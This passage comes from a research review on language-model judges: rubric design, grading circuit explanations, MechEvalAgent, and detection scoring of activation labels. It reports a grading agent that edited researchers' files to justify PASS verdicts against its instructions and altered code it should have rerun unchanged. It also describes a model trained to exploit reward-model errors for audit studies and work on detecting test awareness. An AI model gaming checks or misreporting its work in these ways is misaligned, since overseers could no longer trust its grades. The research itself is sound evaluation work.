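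A broader challenge to detailed rubrics comes from Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND. They compared five ways of having a language model score a text:

- **Single rubric:** the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a score in one call.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **List of items:** the judge gives each item a 0 or 1 in a separate call, and a program adds them up.
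- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into broad criteria and subcriteria, and an optimizer sets their weights.
- **DSPy prompt optimization:** software tunes the prompt on synthetic examples.

Experts had already scored the texts: 235 student essays, 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests, 48 answers to biology questions and 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA. Five models served as judges. The researchers measured the average distance between the judge's score and the experts', adjusted for the length of each scale. The table compares the single rubric with whichever method of splitting they used on each set, and lower numbers mean the judge was closer to the experts.

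| Texts | Splitting method | GPT-4.1, single rubric | GPT-4.1, split | Claude 3.5 Haiku, single rubric | Claude 3.5 Haiku, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology answers | List of items | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| DNA orders | List of items | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.060 | 0.081 |
| Essays | Criteria decomposition | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.180 |
| Responses to harmful requests | Criteria decomposition | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.133 | 0.387 |

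The single rubric was more accurate than splitting for all five judges on every set except the biology answers. Metaprompting did about as well as the single rubric on essays but far worse on the responses to harmful requests, with errors of 0.436 or more. Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default.

Their main result, that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 points, is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the baselines were other models, such as the older Prometheus, that also used the single rubric. The reduction therefore mostly shows that newer or larger models are better graders. The table's comparisons between methods are more relevant.

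Criteria decomposition also differs from asking about single claims because its criteria cover broad qualities. The experts scored the essays on overall impression, which a single overall grade may match better. For the harmful requests, the experts judged essentially one thing, whether the model complied, so there was little to split into separate criteria.

The biology answers are the closest to explanations of circuits, because each question had its own list of 1 to 22 items to look for. Using the list gave a lower error than the single rubric for three of the five judges, although most of the differences were within the margin of error. It also narrowed the range of the judges' errors, from 0.120–0.263 with the single rubric to 0.136–0.155 with the list. Asking about each item separately may therefore help weaker judges most. The judges were all models from 2024 and 2025 without extended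 reasoning, and newer models may benefit less.

Malaquias Junior and colleagues also found that fixed questions make the choice of judge less important. Three judges from different developers ranked 16 chatbots. When each gave overall scores from 1 to 10, the two that differed most agreed on only 7 of the 16 ranks. With yes-or-no questions, they agreed on 14. After the researchers removed about a third of the questions, all three judges agreed on every rank. But the researchers used the same judges and chatbots to choose which questions to remove, so that last improvement may not carry over to new ones. Agreement between judges also doesn't show that the ranking is right.

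Together, these studies suggest that whether splitting a judgment into questions makes it more accurate depends on the questions. They also count against using long lists of general questions under an all-must-pass rule. Short lists of questions about known facts remain defensible, because they caught omissions in the security reports that free-form verdicts missed. Separate answers also show which claim failed, even when the total is no more accurate than an overall verdict.

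### Predicting the answer from the question

If a judge is checking the text, its answers should depend on what the text contains. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how well a classifier could predict a judge's answers from the criterion alone. The judge, a small 2024 model called Qwen2.5-7B, applied about 43,000 HealthBench criteria to responses from each of four other small models. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 0.80 to 0.88, where always guessing the more common answer would give 0.5.

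This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the responses. Some criteria are so hard to meet that nearly every response fails them, which would make even a perfect judge's answers partly predictable. Comparing how predictable the judge's and physicians' answers are would show how much of the effect comes from the judge.

The researchers therefore also changed the responses. For each of 493 criteria, they had a model write one response that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7% of cases, and did the opposite in 17.8%. Some of the responses may have been faulty despite a manual check, but these results suggest that this judge's verdicts often did not depend on what the response said.

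In another test they reversed the criterion and kept the response the same. The judge's answer changed as expected for only 16.8% of one model's responses and 32.2% of another's. This result is harder to interpret, because a response can fail both versions of the criterion. For example, a response that never mentions aspirin neither recommends it nor advises against it. In most cases where the answer stayed the same, the judge had said "no" both times.

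Stronger judges would probably do much better, but the tests are useful for any judge. For the running-fraction circuit, a researcher could change "averages" to "counts" in an explanation and see whether the judge's answer to the question about averaging changes.

### Finding the questions that cause wrong failures

When a text fails several questions, counting the failures treats each question as fully responsible for the same verdict. Asgari and colleagues instead divide the responsibility using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among contributors. The method adds contributors one at a time in random order and assigns each one the average change it causes.

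Shapley values are simple to calculate under all-must-pass. Suppose a text fails *f* questions. Start with an empty rubric, which passes every text, and add the questions in random order. The verdict changes from pass to fail when the first failed question is added, and no later question changes it back. Each of the *f* failed questions is equally likely to come first, so each causes the change with probability 1/*f*, which is its Shapley value. A question that the text passes never causes the change, so its value is 0. The values add up to 1.

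The invented explanation of the running-fraction circuit failed four questions, so each is assigned a quarter of the responsibility. This calculation needs no further calls to the judge, but it assumes that the judge would answer each question the same way in a shorter rubric. In the security experiment, changing the length of the checklist altered 2.1% to 3.5% of answers, about as many as running the judge again did.

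Given texts labeled correct or flawed, a researcher can total each question's shares from the flawed texts, called its *catch credit*, and its shares from the correct texts, called its *false-fail blame*. A question has a *unique catch* when it is the only one that a flawed text fails, so deleting the question would let that text pass.

For example, after Claude Opus had revised the rubric for the payroll environment, all three correct reports failed the same three questions. These required a report to recommend removing public access, to mention missing logs on a second storage account, and to mention a minor gap such as missing resource locks. Each of these questions got a third of the blame for each report, or 1 in total across the three reports, and the other six questions got none.

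Every report, good or bad, failed these three questions. Because that included all six flawed reports, the questions had the highest catch credit in the rubric, and they would have looked like the best questions to someone who checked only flawed reports.

Deleting one of the three questions would not have helped, because the correct reports would still have failed the other two. Deleting all three would have let through two of the flawed reports, including one that missed the lack of logs on the account with the payroll files. The logging question needed to be narrowed to that account. Blame values identify which questions to examine, but someone still has to decide how to fix them, and the values need to be recomputed after each change.

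A question that receives no credit may still be necessary, because it might check for a mistake that does not occur in the labeled texts. For example, if no explanation in a test set confuses averaging with counting, the question about averaging could receive no credit even though it covers a central fact.

### How rubrics drift when models revise them

Asgari and colleagues had three Claude models check the questions for gaps and ambiguities over four rounds, without any labeled reports, and most of the rubrics got worse.

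When the models started from the hand-written questions, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% and 11.1% in two runs with Opus, to 5.6% with Haiku, and to 63.9% with Sonnet. The models mostly added requirements for advice on fixing the problems, which was not part of the task.

The researchers also started from a rubric that Opus had improved using 36 labeled reports. This rubric included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other weakness in the inventory. The rubric caught all 12 reports with an unanticipated omission. Opus deleted the question in nearly every environment, once calling it "the vague completeness check", and the share of these reports caught fell to 25.0% in one run and 8.3% in the other. Sonnet turned the question into a closed list, with a similar result. Haiku kept the question but in several environments added a hint that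 the answer was "yes", and the share fell to 66.7%.

Across all the security rubrics, the models deleted 186 questions. Of these, 78 had a unique catch and only 2 had any false-fail blame, so the models removed useful questions far more often than harmful ones.

The same thing happened with human labels. On RAGTruth, Opus had learned from 48 labeled responses to tolerate minor imprecision, which raised the share of faithful responses it passed among other responses from 42.9% to 71.4%. One round of revision without labels lowered that share to 46.4%. Opus had restored a strict check of every copied detail, contrary to the annotators' labels.

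Having a model write its own tests did not solve the problem. In one experiment, the rubric gave the intended verdict on at least 71 of 72 test reports but passed only 5.6% of the real correct reports. The model had included advice on fixing problems in its examples of good reports, so the tests had the same mistaken standard as the rubric's questions. Revising those questions once with the 36 labeled reports raised the pass rate for real correct reports to over 80%.

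All the revisers were Claude models, and other models might add different requirements. RAND's results are consistent with a wider problem, since in metaprompting a model also rewrites a rubric without checking the result against expert scores.

Allowing a model only to delete or merge questions was much safer. It did no measurable harm to the security rubrics, though on SummEdits it lowered the share of consistent summaries that passed from 78.4% to 70.6%.

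The most reliable safeguard combined three restrictions. The reviser could not change questions that came from people or from labeled examples, add a question that failed a correct report in the labeled set, or delete a question with a unique catch. With these restrictions, nine of ten security rubrics stayed within 5 points of their starting quality on the eight environments set aside for evaluation. Attribution alone was not enough to protect the completeness question, because each environment had only one report with an unanticipated omission. When the researchers held out that report for testing, the question had no unique catch left in the labeled data, so the reviser could delete it.

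## Grading explanations of circuits and interpretability research reports

In 2026 three research groups used language-model judges to grade explanations of circuits or whole interpretability reports. All three restricted the judge's answers, but none split the explanations into claims first. Haklay and colleagues had a judge choose the published description closest to each explanation. Khan and colleagues had two judges rate descriptions on a three-point scale. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues) gave AI agents a yes-or-no checklist and let them run the code behind each report.

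| Text graded | Permitted answers | What the judge compares it with | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of a component or group of components | One of 2 to 7 published descriptions | The published descriptions | Share of components matched to their published role |
| Role of a component | 0, 1 or 2 | A description based on the original program | Lower of two judges' scores, averaged |
| Research report with code and data | PASS or FAIL on each item | The code, the data and the results of running them | PASS only if three separate runs all say PASS |

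### Matching explanations to published ones

Haklay and colleagues gave their agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, six circuits that human researchers had already explained. Two complete the sentence about Mary and John, one in GPT-2 and one in Pythia-160M. The other four pick a year later than a given year, finish an acronym, recall an object's color and recall what is in a box. For each component, the agent could look at attention patterns, see which words its output favored, and run activation patching. It made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component, then wrote a short explanation. Claude also grouped the components by function and described each group.

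GPT-5 was the judge. It received one explanation at a time and matched it to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. This produced two scores:

- *Component functionality accuracy* is the share of components whose explanation GPT-5 matched to the role that the human researchers had given them.
- *Cluster functionality accuracy* applies the same test to the agent's groups. If GPT-5 matches a group of four heads to "name movers" and three of them are name movers in the published account, the group scores 75%. The final figure is the average over groups.

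A third score, *component assignment accuracy*, needs no judge. A program matches the agent's groups to the published groups so that as many components as possible fall in matching groups, then reports the share that do. An agent could score well by grouping the right heads together while misunderstanding what they do.

Haklay and colleagues plot the results without giving exact numbers. They describe the agent as competitive with the human analyses, although it did not consistently match them. A simpler system, which read a fixed set of experimental results once and could not run its own experiments, did about as well as the agent.

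GPT-5 was fairly tightly constrained here because it could not invent a standard of quality and a program could compute the score from its choices. But the task had no "none of these" answer, so even a poor explanation had some chance of a match. The year circuit has only two published descriptions, so random choices would be right half the time, compared with one time in seven for the circuit in Pythia-160M. In the box circuit, 40 of the 64 listed heads have the same role, so a judge that always chose that role would score 62.5%. Scores on different circuits are therefore hard to compare without such baselines.

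Matching also ignores any claim that doesn't help the judge choose. In one example, the agent explained a head that the published account calls a name mover. It wrote that the head promotes the name of the person who isn't acting, that it prefers the first such person mentioned, and that it fails for companies and other non-human entities. The first claim is enough to match the explanation to "name mover". The other two could be false without changing the score, and if they are true, the agent gets no credit for finding something the published description leaves out. With support questions about each claim, the judge would mark down false claims and give credit for true ones.

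### When the published explanation is wrong

A judge that perfectly matches an explanation against the published description still gives the wrong grade if that description is wrong. The supposed previous-token head in Pythia-160M is one example, though its description may be incomplete rather than false, because Haklay and colleagues tested the head on ordinary text, while the published description covered sentences like the one with Mary and John. In either case, an agent that accurately reported the head's inconsistent behavior could lose points.

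The box circuit has a larger problem. Its prompts are lists such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", followed by "Box F contains the". The published account calls 40 heads "value fetchers", meaning that they attend to the correct object and copy it to the end of the prompt. When Haklay and colleagues ran all 40 on 500 prompts, only 12 attended most to the correct object in more than half of the prompts. One head did so in 90% of prompts and another in 2%. For one head, the word its output favored most was a wrong object from the prompt in 66% of cases.

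Some of the weaker heads may still help. The prompts can list seven objects, so a head that attends most to the correct object 30% of the time is doing better than chance. But one description can hardly be accurate for all 40 heads, and a judge that uses it as the reference would reject a correct explanation of the head that attends most to the correct object 2% of the time.

Testing the judge against gold labels would not reveal this kind of error if the labels came from the same published account. Replacing the group description with measurements of each head would help. The rubric could then include a coverage question on whether the explanation states that this head rarely attends to the correct object, and a researcher could check that claim by running the model again.

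### Judges and agents that remember the circuit

The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 is so well known that language models have learned it. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the circuit without giving it experiments or web access, it named 16 of the 18 heads in their reference and gave the published role of each. GPT-5 was less accurate. It named two of the three name movers but mislabeled two heads that detect repeated names as heads that attend to the previous token.

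Nothing in the agent's work made this obvious. Claude never mentioned recognizing the task while analyzing the components, most of its explanations avoided the published terms, and its score was not perfect. Someone who read only the explanations might easily have concluded that the agent had worked everything out from its experiments.

If the agent has memorized the answer, its score overstates how well it can investigate a circuit that nobody has explained. The score may not depend on the explanation at all if the judge has memorized the answer. The agent's example summary begins with "Layer 9, Head 9", and a judge that has memorized this head's role as a name mover could choose the right description from those four words alone. Haklay and colleagues did not measure whether GPT-5 did this. Removing layer and head numbers from explanations would prevent the most direct form of it. A researcher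 could also attach this head's number to a description of a different role and check whether the judge picks the role described or the head's actual role.

A related problem is that a model can often guess what a circuit's components must do, because few circuits have published explanations and most of the tasks are simple. Claude said it didn't recognize the box circuit but still proposed an algorithm much like the published one.

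To find out whether the agent was using its experiments, Haklay and colleagues added noise to the results. For each result they made a shuffled copy, with the same numbers assigned to the wrong tokens, and gave the agent

(1 − *α*) × original result + *α* × shuffled result

At *α* = 0 the agent saw the real results, and at *α* = 1 it saw only shuffled ones. The experiment covered seven values of *α*, with three runs at each. The agent's accuracy on the name-completion circuit hardly changed until *α* reached about 0.7, then fell substantially. The system that could not run experiments showed the same pattern.

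The fall shows that neither system was relying only on memory. The flat part is harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to the correct name. At *α* = 0.7, the correct name keeps 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, while some random token gets about 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. In a single prompt, the random token would look more important. But if every prompt is shuffled differently, the large weight lands on a different token each time, while the correct name keeps its 0.24. An agent that compared ten prompts could find this pattern, so its steady accuracy may reflect careful reading, memory or both.

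The noise test applies only to the agent. Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure based on swapping the weights of two heads. It uses neither judges nor published descriptions, but it evaluates only how the agent grouped the heads.

### Roles taken from the original program

Khan and colleagues used their compiled transformers to avoid both wrong references and famous circuits. They left out two versions of the name-completion task because models might remember them. The remaining 84 circuits, which they call AgenticInterpBench, have 163 components.

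Each component has a written description and one of five tags. An *indicator* detects a yes-or-no property of a token, a *mapper* transforms each token separately, and a *combiner* merges two or more signals. An *aggregator* summarizes several positions, and a *router* moves content from one position to another.

HyVE, the agent that Khan and colleagues tested on these circuits, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the component. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries another, up to three in total. It learns about the five tags only after it has finished, so that they don't influence its reasoning. A program then checks whether each tag is correct. Two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade HyVE's written descriptions and its account of the whole task, and the lower score counts. The table shows HyVE's results with each of four models, with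 description scores rescaled to a maximum of 1.

| Model running HyVE | Tags correct | Description score | Task accounts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

HyVE looks much better when judged by its tags than by its descriptions, especially with Qwen, partly because the tags are easy to guess. In this collection, every attention head is an aggregator or a router, and every MLP layer is a mapper, an indicator or a combiner. There are 72 mappers and 32 aggregators, so someone who labeled every MLP layer a mapper and every attention head an aggregator would get 104 of 163 right without running an experiment. That is 64%, only slightly below the 67% HyVE gets with Qwen.

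The tags also omit most of what an explanation should include. A head that averages marks and a head that counts them are both aggregators, so an agent that confused the two in the running-fraction circuit would still get full credit. Exact matching removes the judge's errors, but the tags are too coarse to detect many of the agent's errors.

The three-point scale captures more of this detail. A description scores 2 if it gives the component's role in the specific task, and 0 if it gives a different role or contradicts the right one. Khan and colleagues give an example of a 0. According to the reference, a head in one circuit counts how often each token has appeared so far, but HyVE described it as mainly preserving information at positions containing the letter c.

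The average does not show how the scores are distributed. An average of 0.5 could mean that every description was partly right, or that half were right and half were wrong. The researchers could have distinguished these cases by reporting how many descriptions received each score.

### Agreement between judges and people

To check the judges, two graduate students in computer science scored some of the same outputs without knowing which model had produced them. They scored 68 descriptions, one from each of the four models for each of 17 components in 10 circuits, and 40 accounts of whole tasks. Cohen's kappa between the two students was 0.83 for descriptions and 0.96 for tasks. Khan and colleagues compared the lower of the two judges' scores with the lower of the two students' scores, and found kappas of 0.76 for descriptions and 0.80 for tasks. For descriptions, they used a version of kappa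 that treats a disagreement between 1 and 2 as less serious than one between 0 and 2.

This agreement is much better than that between language models and the lawyer who evaluated passages from court cases, probably in large part because these judges had a reference. They could compare each description with a correct one, whereas the lawyer had to decide whether a set of passages was sufficient.

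The sample of 17 components is small, and the 68 descriptions are not independent because each component appears four times, so one ambiguous reference can affect four comparisons. An earlier round of scoring used only the outputs of GPT-5.4 and Claude but had 110 descriptions and 62 task accounts. The kappas between judges and students in that round were 0.75 and 0.86, so the main result doesn't depend on the smaller set. However, both sets consist of compiled circuits, and neither kappa measures how often the judges accepted wrong descriptions or rejected right ones.

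Taking the lower of the two judges' scores works like all-must-pass, because an account passes only if both judges accept it. This reduces false accepts, which Khan and colleagues consider worse than false rejects in this setting, but it penalizes some systems more than others. For HyVE running on GPT-5.4, one judge accepted 73% of the task accounts, the other accepted 67%, and both accepted the same 63%, so they disagreed on about 10% + 4% = 14%. For Claude, the figures are 77%, 77% and 75%, so they disagreed on about 4%. The rule lowered GPT-5.4's acceptance rate more because the judges disagreed more often about its accounts.

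These scores also provide a small test of self-preference, since both judges graded explanations from their own model. On whole tasks, each judge scored its own model higher than the other judge did. GPT-5.4 accepted 73% of its own accounts, while Gemini accepted 67% of them. Gemini accepted 90% of its own accounts, while GPT-5.4 accepted 85% of them. On component descriptions, however, GPT-5.4 gave its own text only 0.48, compared with 0.58 from Gemini. The whole-task differences amount to only four or five accounts out of 84, so this is not good evidence for or against self-preference.

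### High scores without good evidence

An explanation can match its reference even if its author did little to check that it was true. Khan and colleagues tested a version of HyVE that skipped its validation experiments and kept its first hypothesis. With GPT-5.4, the description score fell only from 0.46 to 0.45, and the share of correct task accounts from 0.63 to 0.60. The largest drop was with Gemini, where the share of correct task accounts fell from 0.83 to 0.69.

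Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, also analyzed 31 of the circuits without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. It described the whole task correctly about 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did with the same Claude model. It intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. Someone can often tell that a circuit computes a running fraction by looking at its outputs, so the task score is weak evidence of whether an agent understands the components.

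Haklay and colleagues encountered the same limitation when their agent scored no higher than the system that ran no experiments. Researchers who want to reward good experiments need to grade them separately from the conclusion.

High scores on compiled circuits may not carry over to ordinary models either. Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE on ten components of Llama-3-8B linked to adding three numbers. This model has no original program, so the researchers wrote the reference roles based on their own interventions. Three people graded the explanations by majority vote. Claude got eight right and two partly right, and GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had the best description and task scores on the compiled circuits, got only one right and seven wrong. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer when the component's activity was only correlated with it.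 Ten components are too few to rank the models reliably, but Gemini's reversal is large.

A correct claim can also fail a support question. One of these components is an attention head that carries the third number. Claude first hypothesized that it was the main head doing so, but removing it had no effect on the model's accuracy. Claude then proposed that it was a backup, and removing it together with two other heads did lower accuracy. A judge that had only the first experiment might have marked "this head can carry the third number" as contradicted, when the correct answer at that point was that the evidence left the claim open.

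### Letting the judge run the code

Bai and colleagues gave their judges far more evidence. Their system, MechEvalAgent, is a set of agents built on Claude Code that grade a research report along with its plan, code and data. They tested it on 30 research outputs. AI agents produced 20 of these, half by replicating published findings and half by investigating open questions such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other 10 were human researchers' published papers and code.

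The checklist has more than 20 items, although some apply only to certain outputs. Each item gets PASS or FAIL and a short reason. The items cover three areas:

- **Coherence:** whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code follows the plan, and whether the report gives error bars or statistical tests.
- **Reproducibility:** whether each block of code runs and does what the report describes, and whether a new run gives results within 5% of the original.
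- **Generalizability:** whether the finding holds for at least one example in a new model and at least one new input.

To test reproducibility, an agent repeats the experiment using the plan and code but not the report, so it can't copy the reported results. Another agent then compares the two sets of results.

This constrains the judge's answers more than the questions it has to answer. MechEvalAgent never gives an overall grade, but a single item can cover every conclusion in a report, or every important design choice. The judge still has to decide which choices are important and how much justification they need. A FAIL doesn't identify the faulty claim, although the written reason may.

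Running the code exposed errors that the reports did not show. In one replication, an AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between the outputs of a circuit and those of the full model. MechEvalAgent repeated the experiment, got 0.72, and flagged the difference. Bai and colleagues then traced it to a line of code that used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. The human expert had found nothing wrong. For another output, MechEvalAgent found that the code for two of a published paper's experiments was missing.

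Other errors were visible without running anything. One report concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its proposed circuit, but in its own results the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. The human expert also marked this item as failed, but wrote only that the justification was insufficient. Bai and colleagues found that MechEvalAgent's reasons were generally more specific than the experts', which makes them more useful to anyone fixing the report.

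Testing a finding on only one new example is a much weaker requirement. MechEvalAgent could try up to three alternatives, and a finding that held for only 30% of new examples would succeed at least once in three independent attempts about 66% of the time. The experts also objected that some checks on new models were too superficial, such as confirming only that the early layers functioned in a broadly similar way.

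### What the agreement figures mean

Three of the study's authors graded the same outputs with the same checklist, taking an average of 2.2 hours per output. MechEvalAgent usually needed less than 30 minutes for agent-written work and about an hour for human-written work. It agreed with the experts on 86.4% of items for the replications and 80.5% for each of the other two groups.

Bai and colleagues compared this with two restricted versions of the system. One read only the final report, and the other could read the code but not run it. Their agreement with the experts averaged about 45%, mostly because they failed too many items. This is strong evidence that access to code and execution matters, but the gap may also reflect which answers the judges were allowed to give. A judge that reads only the report cannot check whether the code runs. These judges had no "cannot assess" option, so they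 had to guess, and they tended to guess FAIL. They might otherwise have left many items unanswered instead of getting them wrong.

Agreement above 80% is also less impressive than it sounds, because most items pass. The experts found 87 failures in the 30 outputs. If each output had about 20 applicable items and each failure was one failed item, the experts passed about 85% of items, and a judge that always answered PASS would have agreed with them that often. Kappa would have corrected for this, but Bai and colleagues report only plain agreement.

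The failures are more informative, because a judge that always answered PASS would have found none of them. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that experts identified (77%), and reported another 51 failures that the experts had not. In one of the 20 it missed, a report on how models handle several languages gave a neuron's effect as an average across tasks, but the number came from a single translation task.

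It is unclear how many of the 51 additional failures were real. If all of them were, the experts missed more than a third of the failures that either side found. If none were, 43% of MechEvalAgent's reported failures were false alarms. The experts rated its evaluations above 4.7 out of 5 on average, which suggests they found many of the additional failures convincing. But only one expert reviewed each output, the experts were authors of the study, and no one outside the study judged the disputed cases. The count of 51 is also uncertain, because averages in the paper's appendix imply about 137 failures that only MechEvalAgent found, and the paper does not explain the difference.

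The scoring rule probably produced some false alarms. MechEvalAgent graded each output three times, and an item passed only if it passed every time. If an item that deserves to pass has an independent 10% chance of failing each run, it fails 27% of the time under this rule but 3% of the time under a majority vote. With a majority vote, agreement with the experts rose to 89.4%.

### Closed answers to unclear questions

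MechEvalAgent and the experts mostly agreed 90% to 100% of the time on checklist items about whether the plan, code, results and conclusions were consistent, but only 30% to 40% of the time on an item about redundant code. Agreement that low is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question, so they must have interpreted the item differently. When an AI agent had copied a block of code to run it on new inputs, MechEvalAgent called the copy redundant and the experts did not. The item also explicitly exempted corrections of earlier mistakes, but MechEvalAgent sometimes marked them as failures even while noting in its reason that they fixed an error.

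Khan and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked whether HyVE's planned experiments would really test its hypotheses. For example, one hypothesis was that a head computes a running fraction by reading marks from earlier positions, and the plan was to remove the head and see whether the output changed. That would show whether the head matters but not how it works, so the plan earned a 1 out of 2. The two students' agreement on such questions was low, with a kappa of 0.37, compared with 0.83 on descriptions of components. The same students used the same three-point format for both, but they had a correct answer to compare with only when grading the descriptions. Khan and colleagues decided not to use the experiment scores as an official measure.

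A rubric might work better if it asked a narrower question than whether an experiment is sound, such as whether the result would have been different if the head had counted the marks instead of averaging them. The judge would no longer need its own definition of a sound experiment, though someone who knows the circuit would have to choose the alternatives.

A checklist can also limit what a judge finds. Bai and colleagues remark in a footnote that MechEvalAgent seemed to identify even more issues without one, because it was free to explore other aspects of the research. They kept the checklist so that they could compare the agent's answers with the experts'. The observation is anecdotal, and they don't say how many of the extra issues were real. It fits the security experiment, where the hand-written questions missed every weakness their writers had not anticipated.

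MechEvalAgent tended to answer PASS when an item was ambiguous, and in early trials it sometimes edited the researchers' files to justify that answer, although its instructions prohibited this. It also occasionally changed code it was supposed to copy and rerun exactly. Bai and colleagues restricted its file access and used version control to detect changes. A judge that runs experiments should work on a copy of the code, and a program should compare that copy with the original before anyone accepts the result.

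## Grading written explanations of features and activations

A judge can grade a feature label by using it to make predictions. In *detection scoring*, the judge reads the label and a set of passages, then predicts whether the feature is active on each one. As with a rubric, the judge gives only closed answers, and a program computes the score by a fixed rule. But nobody has to write the correct answers, because researchers have already recorded the feature's activations on those passages from the model under study.

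### Testing a label by its predictions

The method grew out of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label the 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. GPT-4 then used only a neuron's label to predict how active that neuron would be on each token of a text. Each label's score reflected how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. Most labels scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

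*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaced the predicted numbers with a yes-or-no answer for each passage, which takes less compute. A variant called fuzzing highlights some tokens in each passage, and the judge says whether those tokens activate the feature.

If a judge using the invented label "names of months, mostly in dates" correctly classifies 9 of 10 passages that activate the feature and 8 of 10 that don't, its balanced accuracy is 85%. That figure depends heavily on how researchers chose the inactive passages. Random passages rarely mention time, so the label "words about time" might score just as well. Inactive passages about weekdays, years and seasons would separate the two labels.

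The score also covers the whole label, so the score alone doesn't show which part is wrong. If the feature is active on every month name, not just those in dates, the second half of the label is wrong. A researcher could test the two claims separately with passages that fit only one of them, such as "the April issue". Mistakes by the judge also lower the score, even when the label is right.

### Checking claims about the input text

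An NLA description is about a single activation, so there is no set of active and inactive passages to test it on. But many of the claims in these descriptions are about what the input text contains, so a judge can check them against that text.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., Anthropic, 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs). The researchers ran an NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the checkable claims from each description, then judged whether each claim was true and how specific it was. The researchers call the rate of false claims substantial and say it stayed roughly flat over training. They describe the judge as generally reliable but sometimes wrong.

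Claims about themes were more often true than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description got the theme right but wrongly claimed that the text referred to a specific chronicle, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". Most of the false claims were, like this one, at least loosely related to the text.

True claims were also more likely to recur across token positions. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim in the final description had appeared at the earlier positions. They advise readers to trust themes and repeated claims more than single details. A grader could report the score for recurring claims separately, but repetition doesn't prove a claim is true, since an NLA can make the same mistake at several positions.

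Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used a judge for the narrower question of whether a description shows that the model suspects it is being tested. It was hard to distinguish references to a test from descriptions of the task's format. "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted because it names a benchmark, but "Indian chemistry exam format" did not. Two authors graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

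They then applied the judge to the descriptions for 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, and counted a transcript as showing test awareness if any one description qualified. Unlike a rule that requires every description to pass, this rule makes a false result more likely with each description judged. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of descriptions, independently, it would flag about 40% of transcripts without test awareness. It flagged only 2 of 50 coding transcripts from ordinary use, and both were conversations about designing evaluations, so its false-accept rate on such text must be well below 1%.

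The rule can also miss cases. In the blackmail test, the model sometimes wrote openly that it suspected a test, yet suspicion appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's own words. The researchers think this is because the 50 tokens came from responses several thousand tokens long, and the suspicious remark was a small part of them. The judge grades only the descriptions that were generated, so it can miss suspicion elsewhere in the response.

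The researchers also used a rubric to grade whole audits. AI agents investigated a Claude model deliberately trained to exploit known errors in a *reward model*, a model that scores responses during training. Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the agents' reports on whether they had found this root cause. An earlier version of the rubric gave too little credit to agents that had found it from the model's activations instead of its training data, so the researchers added a clause. They adjusted the rubric until Claude's grades matched two authors' grades on 22 reports, then froze it. Because they tuned the rubric on those same reports, the match does not show how accurate the grader is on new ones.

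### Three judges that see different things

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) graded explanations separately on three qualities: how much a reader can learn from them, whether the source text supports their claims, and how well they are written. They used the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to judge all three, but gave it different material for each.

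| Judge | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | The explanation and a question, without the source text | One of the listed answers |
| Source support | The explanation and the source text | *Supported*, *contradicted* or *unsupported* for each claim |
| Writing | The explanation only | A list of defects in clarity, coherence and economy |

Like the judge in detection scoring, the utility judge uses the explanation to answer questions with known answers. Twelve classification tasks, with 112 texts each, covered properties such as topic, sentiment, tense and whether a given name appears. The judge also picked the true next 32 tokens of a text from ten candidates and, in a separate task, predicted whether the model would answer a user, refuse, or ask for clarification.

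The source-support judge splits the explanation into claims. It must quote the exact words in the source to call a claim supported or contradicted, but not to call it unsupported. It doesn't assess or score predictions about later text or claims about the model's hidden computation. The writing judge must also quote each defect, and a defect counts only if the quotation appears word for word in the explanation.

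In one source text, "Jonn Hart" was the stage name of a singer whose real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The source-support judge marked the names as contradicted. The writing judge marked them as incoherent because they conflicted with each other, which can be detected without the real name.

### The hard-negative measure

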